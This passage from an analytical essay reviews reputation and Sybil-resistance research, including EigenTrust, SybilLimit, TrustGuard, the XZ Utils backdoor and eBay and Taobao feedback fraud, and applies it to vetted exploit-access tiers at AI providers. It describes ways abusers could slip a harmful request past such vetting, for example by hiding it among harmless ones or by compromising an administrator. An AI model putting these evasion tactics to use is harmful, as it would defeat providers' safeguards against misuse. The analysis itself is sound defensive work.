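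Simple attacks did badly against EigenTrust. When 40% of peers were malicious, always served bad files and praised one another, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust. With it, about 10% were bad, and many of those were honest mistakes. Mutual praise helped the attackers little as long as the network had pre-trusted peers, but greatly raised their scores when it had none.

The attackers did better when they earned some real trust. In a network of 53 good and 20 malicious peers, Kamvar and colleagues varied how often the malicious peers served good files. The malicious peers did the most damage when they served good files half of the time, and 28% of all downloads were bad at that rate. In one run where they served good files 30% of the time, they delivered 1,850 good files and 5,000 bad ones.

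Kamvar and colleagues argue that this strategy works against the attackers' own goal, because they want to stop people from exchanging good files and have to supply them instead. Once good files made up more than 20% of what the attackers supplied, each further increase added more good uploads than bad downloads. The argument is much weaker for AI accounts, because a criminal who asks a model for help with ordinary programming loses nothing and may even need the program.

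Attackers did better still by dividing the work. Some malicious peers, which the paper calls spies, served only good files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices who served only bad ones. For 500 good uploads, the attackers achieved about 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as when each peer mixed good files with bad. EigenTrust never exposes the spies, because a peer's score depends on the files it serves and doesn't fall when its accomplices serve bad ones.

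Kamvar and colleagues also discuss two attacks that they don't simulate. In one, an adversary creates thousands of peers and discards each after using it to supply a single bad file. Since 10% of downloads go to peers with no reputation, the adversary can take over that share and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues propose making identities harder to create, for example by asking newcomers to read distorted text from an image. That is now a weak barrier because account merchants can have these tests solved cheaply.

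In the other attack, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred requests and a good file the other 99 times. EigenTrust does not address this attack, because its ratings can make the virus spreader look more trustworthy than an honest peer. Over a hundred downloads, an honest peer with a 5% error rate earns 95 minus 5, or 90 points, while the virus spreader earns 99 minus 1, or 98.

That was tolerable in 2003, when people mostly traded music and videos and the main nuisance was decoys. Cutting bad files from 87% to 10% made such a network usable. An AI provider worried about working exploits faces a problem closer to the virus case, because an attacker may want only one harmful success among a hundred harmless requests.

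### Why trust needs a starting point

Other reputation systems also need something like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers to resist fake identities. Friedman, who had studied easily replaced pseudonyms with Resnick, showed this with Alice Cheng in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005). The paper treats a reputation system as a function that takes a network of ratings and gives each member a score. The function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are. If two members swapped names and ratings, they would swap scores too.

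Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks unless it ranks everyone equally. The proof works by copying the network. Suppose Ruth ranks highest in a network of 1,000 people and an attacker ranks near the bottom. The attacker creates 1,000 fake accounts and has them rate one another in the same pattern as the real network, so one fake account has Ruth's place in the copy. A symmetric function scores accounts only by the pattern of ratings, so it must give that account the same score as Ruth. The attacker then controls an account tied for the highest rank.

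An attack much smaller than copying a whole network can be enough. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives the stronger theorem that a symmetric function cannot guarantee resistance even against an attacker who adds a single account.

EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers is symmetric. So is a method in which the walker restarts from a randomly chosen account, because a fake is as likely as a real person to be the starting point. Liu and colleagues give a bound for one such method, which scores accounts by whether the walker reaches them. If a share ρ of restarts lands on the attacker's fakes, the attacker's score can rise from x to at most (1 − ρ)x + ρ. An attacker with a score of 1% who owns 900 of 1,000 accounts could reach about 90%.

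The solution is to measure trust from a fixed point that the attacker does not control. One such measure, maximum flow, treats each rating as a pipe, with higher ratings making wider pipes, and calculates how much water could run from a trusted account to the account in question. An attacker can build wide pipes among the fakes, but water can reach them only through the pipes created by honest people's ratings of the attacker, so no fake can receive more than those pipes carry.

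Cheng and Friedman set out general conditions for this kind of protection. Trust must not increase as a chain gets longer, splitting a link among several fakes must not create more trust, and adding chains must not lower a score. The trusted starting point must also be honest. If these conditions hold, no fake can score higher than the attacker could have scored alone.

An attacker may also rise in the ranking by pulling someone else down. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe maximum flow as safe against this too, while Loiseau's slides list it as unsafe. A small example supports Loiseau:

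- The trusted account gives Max a rating of 3 and Yusuf a rating of 2, and Max gives Yusuf a rating of 2.
- Yusuf can receive 2 units directly and 2 through Max, so he scores 4 and outranks Max, who scores 3.
- Max splits himself into two accounts. One keeps the incoming rating of 3, and the other holds the rating of Yusuf but receives nothing.
- Yusuf's score falls to 2, and Max's first account outranks him with 3.

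A stricter measure called PathRank scores each account only by its strongest chain from the trusted account. Anyone who outranks Max must have a chain that does not depend on him, so Max cannot cut it. Loiseau's slides list PathRank as resistant to both inflated scores and this kind of manipulation. But PathRank ignores how many independent people trust someone, which is often the most useful thing to know.

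Even a perfect limit on each identity's score doesn't limit how many fakes an attacker can get admitted. Suppose Max has a rating of 3 and gives a rating of 3 to each of 100 fakes. The maximum flow to each fake, calculated separately, is 3, so a system that admits everyone who scores at least 2 will admit Max and all 100 fakes. Stannat and colleagues compare the total score of all an attacker's identities with the score the attacker could get honestly. Under maximum flow, the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as the attacker adds fakes.

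A system can prevent this by calculating one flow for everybody at once and having each admitted account use up one unit. With an incoming rating of 3, Max can then get at most three accounts admitted, however many he creates.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

In 2006, Haifeng Yu and colleagues introduced SybilGuard, which was designed to limit the number of fakes. It replaces ratings with a network of real relationships, in which two people are linked only if they know and trust each other. An attacker can invent any number of people and link them together, but can link a fake to an honest person, forming an "attack edge", only by deceiving that person. A million fakes behind 50 attack edges have only 50 links to the honest part of the network.

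To decide whether one user, Vera, should accept another, Sam, both trace long routes through the network from friend to friend. Vera accepts Sam if their routes cross. Each user forwards routes by a fixed rule, so all routes arriving from one friend go on to the same next friend. Honest users' routes spread widely and almost always cross. A fake's route can reach the honest part of the network only across an attack edge, and all routes that cross the same attack edge in the same direction then follow the same path. Users along that path record whose routes arrive over each link in a register that has only as many places as a route has steps, so the fakes behind one attack edge have to share those places.

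In a network of n honest people, the number of fakes SybilGuard accepts per attack edge grows roughly as √n log n. It was nearly 2,000 in a simulated network of a million people. Yu and colleagues' SybilLimit (2008) uses many short routes instead of a few long ones and reduces the number to the order of log n, or about 10 per attack edge in a network of that size. An attacker who deceives 50 people could therefore get up to about 100,000 fakes past SybilGuard but only about 500 past SybilLimit. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method based on the same assumptions could improve on SybilLimit by more than a factor of log n.

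Those assumptions are demanding:

- **The person doing the checking is honest.** This is the trusted starting point again.
- **Attack edges are scarce.** In the million-person network, SybilGuard loses its guarantee at about 15,000 attack edges. SybilLimit tolerates many more, but its guarantee also fails eventually.
- **The honest part of the network is well connected.** A route that chooses friends at random must soon be able to end up almost anywhere in it. Researchers call such a network fast-mixing. If honest people live in separate communities with few links between them, a small community can look just like a cluster of fakes.

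SybilLimit is still a large improvement over ordinary vouching. In Douceur's analysis, an attacker with enough accepted identities could vouch for any number of new ones. Under SybilLimit, the number of fakes depends on how many honest people the attacker has deceived, and deceiving more people is much harder than creating more accounts.

### Fakes on Tuenti and Renren

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes SybilRank, a related method used on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with about 11 million users. SybilRank gives all the initial trust to a few accounts that staff have checked, then spreads it along friendships. It stops after about log n rounds, when trust has reached most of the honest network but little has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends,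 so that popularity alone does not raise its rank, and staff examine the lowest-ranked accounts.

About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, as most likely to be fake, deserved suspension. When Tuenti relied on user reports, only about 5% of the accounts its staff inspected were fake. SybilRank therefore let staff find far more fakes per hour of review. However, the 90% figure covers only the lowest-ranked accounts, so it doesn't measure how many fakes had enough real friends to rank higher.

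In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), Yang, Wilson and colleagues reported that most of the fake accounts they studied on Renren, a large Chinese social network, had befriended ordinary users and blended into the network. They built a detector from known fakes supplied by Renren, used it to catch more than 100,000 accounts, and studied these together with about 560,000 fakes that Renren had already caught. Only a small portion were linked to any other fake. Yang and colleagues concluded from the timing of the links between fakes that attackers had created most of them by accident.

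Fake accounts on Renren didn't need to vouch for one another because enough strangers accepted their friend requests. This undermines the assumption that attack edges are scarce. If each of 1,000 fakes gets one real person to accept its friend request, there are 1,000 attack edges. A limit of 10 fakes per edge would then allow 10,000 fakes, so the limit, though correct, would exclude none of the 1,000.

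The results from Tuenti and Renren can both be right, because each group studied the fakes that its own method could find. SybilRank looks for accounts with weak connections to trusted users, so the fakes it finds will be weakly connected. Yang and colleagues started from accounts that Renren had mostly caught by other means. Analysing links probably catches careless fakes with little effort but misses those whose owners have taken the trouble to befriend real people. Fakes on Renren managed this because users lost nothing by accepting a stranger's request.

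### What carries over to AI providers

An AI provider cannot adopt these algorithms unchanged. In a file-sharing network, a peer who receives a bad file can report it. But when someone asks an AI model for an exploit, no other user sees the result, and the victim may never learn which model was used, so EigenTrust would have no ratings to work with.

Letting users vouch for one another would usually be a bad way for a provider to create ratings. Suppose OpenAI gave Daybreak Blue to anyone recommended by five accounts in good standing. The rule would depend only on the pattern of recommendations, which an attacker with a few dozen farmed accounts could reproduce. The impossibility result covers this rule even though OpenAI is a central authority, because the rule doesn't use that authority.

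**Trust has to start from anchors that the attacker cannot create.** Both companies largely do this by starting their tiers with passports, company registers and professional certificates. These anchors vary in strength. Anybody can register a company and wait a year, but credit for discovering a vulnerability is harder to fake because somebody has to find a real flaw and an outside body has to record it.

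A small testing firm applying for Red Team Access may offer a client reference, which is in effect a rating by another organisation. This anchor can fail because two front companies could write references for each other, just as D and E praised each other in the five-peer example. The firm would still need the other evidence Anthropic requires, but the reference would prove nothing. A reference is useful if it comes from a client that the attacker could not have set up, such as a well-known bank, and if Anthropic contacts that client directly.

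**Each person who vouches for others should be able to admit only a few people.** In these schemes, an approved organisation's administrator is the closest equivalent to the honest user on an attack edge, which is a trust link between an honest user and a fake one. Anthropic's seat caps in its two upper tiers serve the same purpose as SybilLimit's bound on the number of fake accounts accepted per attack edge. Administrators also count towards the caps, so an attacker cannot get around them by appointing more administrators. The caps are similar in this respect to the single shared flow, where each admitted account uses up a unit.

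Defense Access, which has no default cap for organisations, fails the same test. Anthropic may accept this because the work the tier allows is less dangerous and because large companies have thousands of engineers who need it. But the cap could vary with an organisation's size, so that one with 4,000 engineers could have 4,000 seats and one with 12 could have 15.

The upper caps could be tighter in the same way. Anthropic already asks Red Team applicants for the rough size of their team. If a team of six can fill all 75 Red Team seats, a dishonest administrator has room for 69 fakes. A cap of eight would leave room for only two fakes, but an honest team would have to ask for another seat when it hired a third new person.

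Attack edges look scarcer here than on Renren. An administrator who adds a stranger to a security team risks the employer's access and probably their own job, while a Renren user risked almost nothing. But the provider has to approve many organisations, and Kamvar and colleagues advised having very few pre-trusted peers because one bad choice does so much harm. If a provider approved 2,000 organisations and attackers controlled an administrator at one in 500, four organisations would be compromised. At 75 seats each, attackers could hold up to 300 seats.

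A provider can also handle EigenTrust's spies better than EigenTrust could. It knows which administrator admitted each user, so when it catches a user misusing a tier, it can revoke the administrator's power to add people and recheck everyone else they admitted. The provider would need to distinguish dishonest administrators from unlucky ones, since any large employer will eventually hire someone who misbehaves. A harsh rule would also discourage companies from reporting their own problems.

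Limits on vouching are less effective for AI tiers than for peer-to-peer networks. A decoy supplier in a peer-to-peer network needs many accounts because each does a little harm, so reducing 1,000 fakes to 10 removes most of the damage. Someone who wants a single working exploit from an AI model needs only one seat. The limits hinder a reseller who wants 70 seats to rent out, or an attacker who wants to spread a suspicious project over many users, but they do not stop a compromised administrator from using an account the provider has already approved.

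## Good behaviour followed by exploitation

Fear of losing an approved account might stop its holder from abusing it, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when that fear is enough.

### What a user stands to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. A firm that cheats loses its customers, but this hurts only if it was earning more from them than it could earn elsewhere. The firm will therefore keep its promise only if the present value of those extra future earnings exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. They quote Adam Smith's earlier remark that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because people trust them with precious metals.

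The same reasoning applies to a user with a vetted tier. Let v be what the tier is worth to the user each month, over and above the next best option. Let d be the value the user puts on a dollar next month compared with a dollar now, and p the probability that abuse costs the user the tier for good. Keeping the tier brings dv next month, d²v the month after, and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). Abuse brings a gain G but puts that sum at risk, so the threat of losing the tier deters the user if

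G < p·d·v / (1 − d)

Take some illustrative numbers. If v is $200, d is 0.99 and p is 0.9, future access is worth $19,800 and the threat deters any gain below $17,820. A user who could sell an exploit for $10,000 has reason to stay honest, while one who could sell it for $30,000 does not, if conscience and criminal law are left aside. The threshold is sensitive to every term:

| Change to the example | Largest gain the threat can deter |
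|---|---|
| None | $17,820 |
| Abuse costs the user the tier one time in ten (p = 0.1) | $1,980 |
| The user cares much less about the future (d = 0.9) | $1,620 |
| A rival's service would give the user $180 of the $200 (v = $20) | $1,782 |
| The user has no honest use for the tier (v = 0) | $0 |

The last row describes the attacker whom providers worry about most. This attacker doesn't value continued access, so the threat of losing it is no deterrent, however good detection becomes. That leaves entry cost and prevention. The attacker will not bother if reaching the tier costs more than the abuse is worth, and will fail if the model refuses or a monitor blocks the answer. Entry cost deters abuse only in advance, since money already spent gives nobody a reason to behave afterwards. Prosecution might still deter an attacker who applied under his own name, but if he rented a student's passport,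 the student would have to answer to the police instead.

Charging more reduces an honest user's stake, because the fee comes out of what the user gains from the tier. If the $200 in the example is what remains after a $20 subscription, raising the subscription to $120 halves the stake. Honest users have more to lose when a tier offers generous access at a low price.

Klein and Leffler assume that a cheating firm cannot return to the industry under a new name, which is roughly what a passport check tries to ensure. They show that a higher price makes a good name more valuable but also makes each dishonest sale more profitable. At an interest rate of 5%, some price will still keep a firm honest as long as cheating doesn't let it expand output to more than 20 times its honest level. Software can increase an account's use of a model by far more than that, so an abuser may be able to fit years'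 worth of use into a weekend. Limiting how fast a vetted account can work would therefore reduce G, but it would also slow down a defender in an emergency.

### Users who are about to leave

The condition is reassuring about genuine businesses that expect to keep operating. Suppose a testing firm gets $5,000 a month of value from its tier. With the same d and p, the threat of losing the tier deters the firm from exploiting it for any gain up to $445,500. If the firm expects to close in three months, the threshold falls to about $13,200, because it has only three months of access left to lose.

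A seller who plans to leave a market no longer needs a good reputation and can cheat as much as possible before leaving. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call this the exit problem. They consider it extremely difficult to combat and say it affects most trust systems.

Kerr and Cohen also simulated related attacks on five published trust systems, in a market where sellers could open new accounts freely and buyers discovered fraud only after 14 days. Some cheats behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then started again with a new account. They earned more than honest sellers under three of the five systems, though only about 1% more under one of these. Cheats who skipped the honest period earned between 2.3 and 56 times as much as honest sellers, and more than the first group of cheats under four of the five systems.

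Two thirds of the simulated sellers cheated in some way, so the exact figures are a poor guide to real markets. The comparison still makes sense, because building a good record wastes time if a new account works nearly as well. Attackers who build a record before exploiting it are therefore likely to be a bigger problem in vetted tiers, where accounts are hard to replace, than among ordinary accounts.

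In another simulated attack, sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. This strategy beat honest selling under four systems and failed badly under the fifth, which makes a seller stake trust in proportion to the value of each sale. An AI provider would be open to the same attack if it let users earn access to exploit development by asking harmless questions. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by not promoting users for good usage.

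*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) tracked the sales and feedback of ordinary eBay seller accounts over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 163 a week after ten weeks without the negative rating, and 43 with it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% more rapidly than the first and did much less damage to sales.

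Later complaints arrive faster, which fits the incentive condition, because once a seller's reputation has lost much of its value, protecting the rest is worth less effort. Buyers might instead have become more willing to complain about a seller who already had a bad mark. To test this, a student read pairs of first and second negative comments in random order. The student judged the second comment nastier 51% of the time, which is no different from chance, so buyers do not seem to have become harsher.

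Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. This is what one would expect if some sellers decided to go and then cashed in their good names. But at least four other explanations would produce the same pattern:

- A seller who falls ill or runs out of money ships late, collects complaints and then closes.
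- Bad luck brings several complaints, sales fall, and the seller leaves because the business no longer pays.
- Anybody who stops suddenly, for whatever reason, leaves some last orders unfilled, and those buyers complain.
- A thief takes over an established account and uses it for fraud until eBay closes it.

Only the deliberate seller and the thief resemble an abuser of a vetted tier. The eBay study's figures do not separate these two from the other cases, so they show that quality falls before exit but not how often anyone planned the decline. Some apparent exits may not have been real, since Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) noted in an earlier version of the study that sellers with bad records might return under a new identity.

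A provider could still use the pattern to decide when to recheck a testing firm. A firm that is shrinking, has changed owners or is about to lose its accreditation has less to lose than it did when it was approved. Rechecking at those times would catch some changes that an annual review would miss, but it would also burden firms that are merely having a bad year.

### Why a good record wears out

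A user who isn't planning to leave can also exploit a good record a little at a time. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that nobody can forever keep a reputation for behaviour against their own interests if others observe that behaviour imperfectly.

Their model has one long-lived player, such as a firm, and a succession of customers who each deal with it once. The firm is one of two types. A committed firm always acts the same way, for example by making an effort. A normal firm does whatever is most profitable in the long run. Customers never see the effort itself, only a public signal that depends partly on chance, such as whether a product breaks. Each customer uses all the past signals to estimate the probability that the firm is committed, and this probability is the firm's reputation.

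The theorem needs three assumptions:

- **No signal is conclusive.** Every signal can follow any action, so a broken product never proves that the firm was lazy.
- **Signals are informative in bulk.** With enough of them, customers can work out from the frequencies what the firm has been doing.
- **The good behaviour is not in a normal firm's immediate interest.** Customers have a single best response to a committed firm, which is to trust it, and a normal firm whose customers trust it does better in that round by slacking.

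Under these assumptions, if the firm is normal, customers' belief that it is committed falls to zero with probability one. A firm with a long good record loses very little from one lapse, because customers attribute a single bad signal to chance. It therefore has reason to lapse occasionally, but customers eventually infer from the frequency of bad signals that it is not committed.

An established reputation can survive one bad signal but not sustained bad behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a committed firm produces a bad signal 10% of the time and a lazy one 50% of the time. If customers are 50% sure that a new firm is committed, one bad signal lowers their confidence to 17%. If they are 99% sure about an established firm, one bad signal lowers it only to 95%. But if the established firm then becomes lazy and half of its signals are bad, their confidence falls to about 37% after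 ten signals and below 1% after twenty.

Despite this result, a patient firm in such games can still earn a great deal early on from the mere possibility that it is committed. Cripps and colleagues say their theorem leaves this short-run effect intact. Under perfect monitoring, customers would see every lapse, so the first one would reveal the firm's type, and fear of that could keep the firm honest permanently.

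Vetted access to an AI model fits the first assumption well, because a dual-use request looks the same whoever sends it. Someone who has made 2,000 legitimate requests can then make an illegitimate one, and a reviewer who knows their record will probably give them the benefit of the doubt.

Unlike the one-time customers in the model, a provider deals with the same user for years and keeps its risk assessments private. A follow-up by Cripps and colleagues, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), covers this situation by extending the result to reputations that the long-lived player cannot observe.

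The theorem guarantees that an opportunist eventually becomes known, but not how soon, and an abuser may have everything they wanted by then. It also relies on many small lapses, so it doesn't help against somebody who behaves perfectly for a year and lapses once.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if uncertainty is continually renewed. Other economists have modelled this by letting a firm's type change over time, for instance when new owners take over. Customers then never become quite sure of the firm, so recent signals always count and every lapse damages its reputation. This is an argument against providers treating an old account's trustworthiness as settled, as some platforms do by treating older accounts more leniently.

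### Penalising sudden change

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005) designed *TrustGuard* to build this attention to recent behaviour into a trust score for peer-to-peer networks. It targets members who build up a good reputation, exploit it, and build it up again, a cycle that Salehi-Abari and White (2010) call the con-man attack. An ordinary average of past ratings handles this attack poorly, because a short period of bad behaviour barely lowers the average after a long period of good behaviour.

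TrustGuard divides time into intervals and calculates a member's trust value in interval i as

TV[i] = α·R[i] + β·H[i] + γ·D[i]

R[i] is the average rating, from 0 to 1, in the current interval. H[i] is a weighted average over a fixed number of earlier intervals. D[i] is R[i] − H[i], so it is negative when a member is behaving worse than before. The weight γ is small when D[i] is positive and larger when it is negative, so members lose trust faster than they regain it.

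In one of their simulations, Srivatsa and colleagues set α to 0.2, β to 0.8, and γ to 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. If a member with a perfect history suddenly does nothing but cheat, R is 0, H is 1 and D is −1, so the trust value drops from 1 to 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2). If the member cheats until H has fallen to 0 and then reforms completely, the first good interval raises the value to only 0.25 (0.2 + 0.05).

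A drop to 0.6 is rather mild for a member who has just cheated everybody. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend weighting declines more heavily than β, though their simulation did not do so. With a weight of 1, the same member's score would fall straight to zero.

Srivatsa and colleagues measured resistance to attack as the long-run average of a member's actual good behaviour minus the trust the system gives in return. The larger this gap, the better attackers have to behave for the trust they receive. In the simulations, malicious members switched between good and bad behaviour every 10 time units. With a simple non-adaptive score, the gap was almost zero. With TrustGuard, it depended heavily on how far back the system looked: histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals gave gaps in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. The researchers also changed α and β between the shortest and longest histories, so the longer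 history may not account for the whole improvement.

An attacker who knows how far back a reputation system's records go can time their behaviour to match. If the system keeps only the last five intervals, five good ones erase any earlier bad behaviour, so the easiest strategy is to switch between good and bad behaviour every five intervals. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore store recent behaviour in detail and older behaviour in coarser summaries, which lets eight stored numbers cover 256 intervals. Without these summaries, a member who had behaved badly for 100 time units regained their reputation in 10.

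All of this works against people who come back. It does much less against a single final act, for three reasons.

The score falls only after the abuse. When the member in the example starts cheating, the people he cheats see a trust value of 1. TrustGuard makes it harder for him to repeat the attack, but that doesn't deter an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Delays in updating scores make this worse. Srivatsa and colleagues describe members who cheat while the server that settles disputes is offline, so their scores stay high until it returns and then collapse.

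The measure of success is also an average over unlimited time, so a weekend of abuse doesn't change it, however much damage the abuse does. That is sensible for a network designed to keep a high share of good transactions over the years, but an AI provider may care more about the most damage a user could do in one weekend.

Finally, the score depends on proportions, so a user who hides one harmful request among 99 harmless ones has an R of 0.99 and, with the simulation's weights, a trust value of 0.996. Raising the weight on declines to 1 lowers the trust value only to 0.988. Like EigenTrust with its virus spreader, TrustGuard would rank this user among the most trustworthy unless the provider weighted each request by the harm it could do.

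To guard against repeat offenders, a provider that suspends a user's tier for misuse could restore it in stages and keep the incident on record for years, instead of returning the user to full access after 30 days without another incident.

### XZ Utils

The best-documented case of someone earning trust for years and then abusing it is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of open-source file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for many years as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how a contributor using the name Jia Tan took over much of the work.

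Jia Tan sent a first small change in October 2021 and several more over the following months, all of which still look harmless. In April 2022, somebody called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's changes were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A second stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in. When Collin explained that he was dealing with long-term mental health problems, Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand the project to someone else.

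Many of the email addresses behind this pressure appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to help Jia Tan. If so, the attacker combined a record of genuine work with a small Sybil attack, in which fake users demanded Jia Tan's promotion.

By late June 2022, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. At the end of December, Jia Tan was adding changes to the project without needing anyone's approval. Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023 and, two days later, arranged to be added as a recipient of reports from Google's automated bug-finding service. The promotion therefore also gave the attacker some control over who would hear about problems.

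The abuse began on February 23, 2024, almost 28 months after Jia Tan's first contribution and nearly 14 months after Jia Tan was known to have direct access. Jia Tan hid a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers, in material that reviewers were unlikely to examine closely. A new release containing it came out the next day. In late March, Debian, a major Linux distribution, received messages under more unfamiliar names urging it to adopt the latest version.

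Andres Freund, a developer with no role in the project, found the backdoor and privately warned Debian and other distributors on March 28. Debian went back to an earlier version the same day. By then the compromised releases had been available for about a month.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or what they wanted, so any account of their incentives is a guess. But the case looks very much like v = 0, because maintaining a compression library for free is a burden, and someone who took on the role only to abuse it would hardly mind losing it. A pledge of good conduct or a longer probation would probably not have helped, since the attacker had already waited more than two years.

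Checks on whether Jia Tan was authorised would also have found nothing wrong. Duo quotes Feross Aboukhadijeh, the founder of the security company Socket, who pointed out that the attack came from the person entitled to publish the software. A vetted user who abuses a tier would pass such checks too, because they are authorised to use it.

A routine cleanup nearly stopped the attack. In late February, a developer working on another part of Linux proposed removing an unnecessary connection to XZ's code. Cox believes this would have defeated the backdoor, and the attacker may have hurried because of it. Removing the connection would limit the damage any XZ maintainer could do, honest or not, without anyone having to suspect Jia Tan.

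The Jia Tan case is a single, failed attack. Attackers whose backdoors nobody has found do not appear in timelines, so we cannot infer from this case how common such patience is. It does show that at least one attacker was willing to do more than two years of useful work for access to a very large number of computers. An exploit against a single company is worth much less, and few criminals would work that long for it. But Jia Tan had to give away work on other people's software while waiting, whereas a dishonest tester with tiered AI access can spend those months using the model for paid work.

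### When one abuse is enough

Distributors could undo much of the XZ attack by going back to an earlier version, because they still controlled what their users would install next. TechTarget quotes Freund as saying that few Linux distributions had adopted the bad versions, and most of those only in pre-release software. An AI provider has no equivalent remedy, because once a model has written a working exploit, the user keeps a copy even if the provider closes the account.

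How much fast revocation helps depends on what the abuser needs. A gang that wants a model's help throughout a two-week intrusion loses most of the benefit if the provider cuts it off on day three. Fast revocation therefore reduces G, and the abuse has to continue for long enough to produce several warning signs. Somebody who needs a single exploit may have it within an hour, so revocation on day three would come too late even if the provider detects every abuse.

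AI providers therefore have to check each request for abuse, however good the user's record is. They are better placed to do this than eBay, which learns of a fraud only when a buyer complains. They see each request before they answer it, so they can refuse it, ask for evidence of authorisation, or hold it for a human to review. When GPT-5.5 refuses a vetted user's request to attack a live target, the refusal protects the target from that use of the model even if the vetting failed, although an abuser can still obtain a working demonstration of the attack.

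The tier exists to let exploit requests through, and honest testers make most of them, so any extra check falls mostly on those testers. A provider that treated every exploit request with full suspicion would in effect abolish the tier. One compromise is to reserve the slowest checks for the few requests where a single success would do great harm, such as an attack on an unpatched flaw in widely used software. For an exploit that works only against a flaw patched two years ago, the provider can rely on revoking access after misuse.

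A provider that discovers abuse afterwards can still make the model's answer less useful to the attacker. If it learns that a model wrote an exploit for an unknown flaw, it can warn the software's maker, who may be able to publish a fix before the attacker uses the exploit. To know whom to warn, the provider needs a record of what the model wrote. Anthropic may have no such record for organisations it allows to use its cyber programme with no data retention.

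## How marketplace reputations are bought and faked

Jia Tan did more than two years of real work to earn the trust of the XZ project. Sellers in online marketplaces have quicker ways to get a good record. They trade worthless items for praise, stage sales, refund customers who leave five stars, or take over a name that somebody else built. The evidence on these methods comes from ordinary seller accounts, and none of it concerns AI accounts, vetted or not. But it shows what different kinds of record cost to fake, and AI providers rely on some of the same kinds.

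### Penny sales on eBay

In the mid-2000s, eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale. A positive rating from a new trading partner added one point to a member's feedback score, whether the item cost a penny or $10,000.

Jennifer Brown and John Morgan of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for people exploiting eBay's feedback system. The university's news release, *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), reports that 526 sellers posted 6,526 listings for almost worthless items between June and December 2005, and that 5,127 of the items sold. More than 80% of the listings had a fixed price of one cent. eBay charged 30 cents in fees for such a listing, so the seller lost 29 cents on the sale, but both seller and buyer could gain a feedback point. Brown and Morgan bought a one-cent e-book about feedback from three sellers and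 received a three-page file with advice to buy 100 nearly free items and so reach a score of 100 within days.

One seller posted 304 of these offers in June 2005, at a net loss of $87.64. Once his score reached 598, he began offering undeveloped land with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. A single sale at $2,200 would have brought in 25 times what he had spent on feedback. Brown and Morgan found that he received no positive feedback for the land. This is suspicious but doesn't prove fraud, because many eBay buyers left no feedback.

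eBay already had a rule that made padding harder. Klein, Lambertz and colleagues (2007), in *The Actual Structure of eBay's Feedback Mechanism*, explain that one member could move another's score by only one point, however often they traded. Someone who wanted 500 points therefore needed 500 different accounts to praise him. The penny market helped to supply them, because it brought together strangers who all wanted the same thing.

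In 2008 eBay relaxed this rule to reward repeat business, announcing that the same partner could add a point every week (*Upcoming Changes to Feedback*, 2008). Ten accomplices could now produce 500 points in 50 weeks. Dini and Spagnolo (2009, *Buying reputation on eBay*) were still able to buy cheap positive feedback under the new rules in field experiments. They concluded that the changes had made the system less reliable against bought feedback. The weekly allowance is probably a large part of the reason.

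They also concluded that the changes had made it less vulnerable to retaliation, which is another way to get an undeserved record. A buyer who left a negative rating risked getting one back. Klein and colleagues found that waiting until the last minute to complain did not help, because eBay's system always gave the other side time to respond. The buyer and seller could also agree to withdraw their ratings, so a dishonest seller had a reason to retaliate and then offer to withdraw both. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers and abolished mutual withdrawal, which made complaining safer but left positive ratings easy to get.

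Sellers who buy their reputations are not always dishonest. Cabral and Hortacsu's theoretical model suggests that better sellers gain more from building up early feedback through purchases, since they can expect to profit from a good reputation for longer. If better sellers usually did the padding, it would do buyers little harm, but whether they do depends on which sellers pay for feedback in practice.

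### Staged sales on Taobao

Penny listings are easy to recognise, since few honest shops sell one-cent e-books. On Taobao, a Chinese marketplace with millions of small sellers, an industry developed to stage sales that look real. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, studied five websites where sellers hired people to pretend to buy from them. A staged sale of physical goods went roughly like this:

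1. The seller deposits the price of the goods and a commission with the website, and describes the purchase to be made.
2. A worker takes the task. Many tasks tell the worker to search for the product, browse other shops first, or chat with the seller as a customer would.
3. The worker pays through Taobao's escrow service, which holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery.
4. The seller ships nothing, or occasionally an empty package, and gives Taobao a parcel-tracking number bought from the website for 40 to 70 cents.
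5. A few days later the worker confirms delivery and leaves top marks. The website then repays the worker and adds most of the commission.

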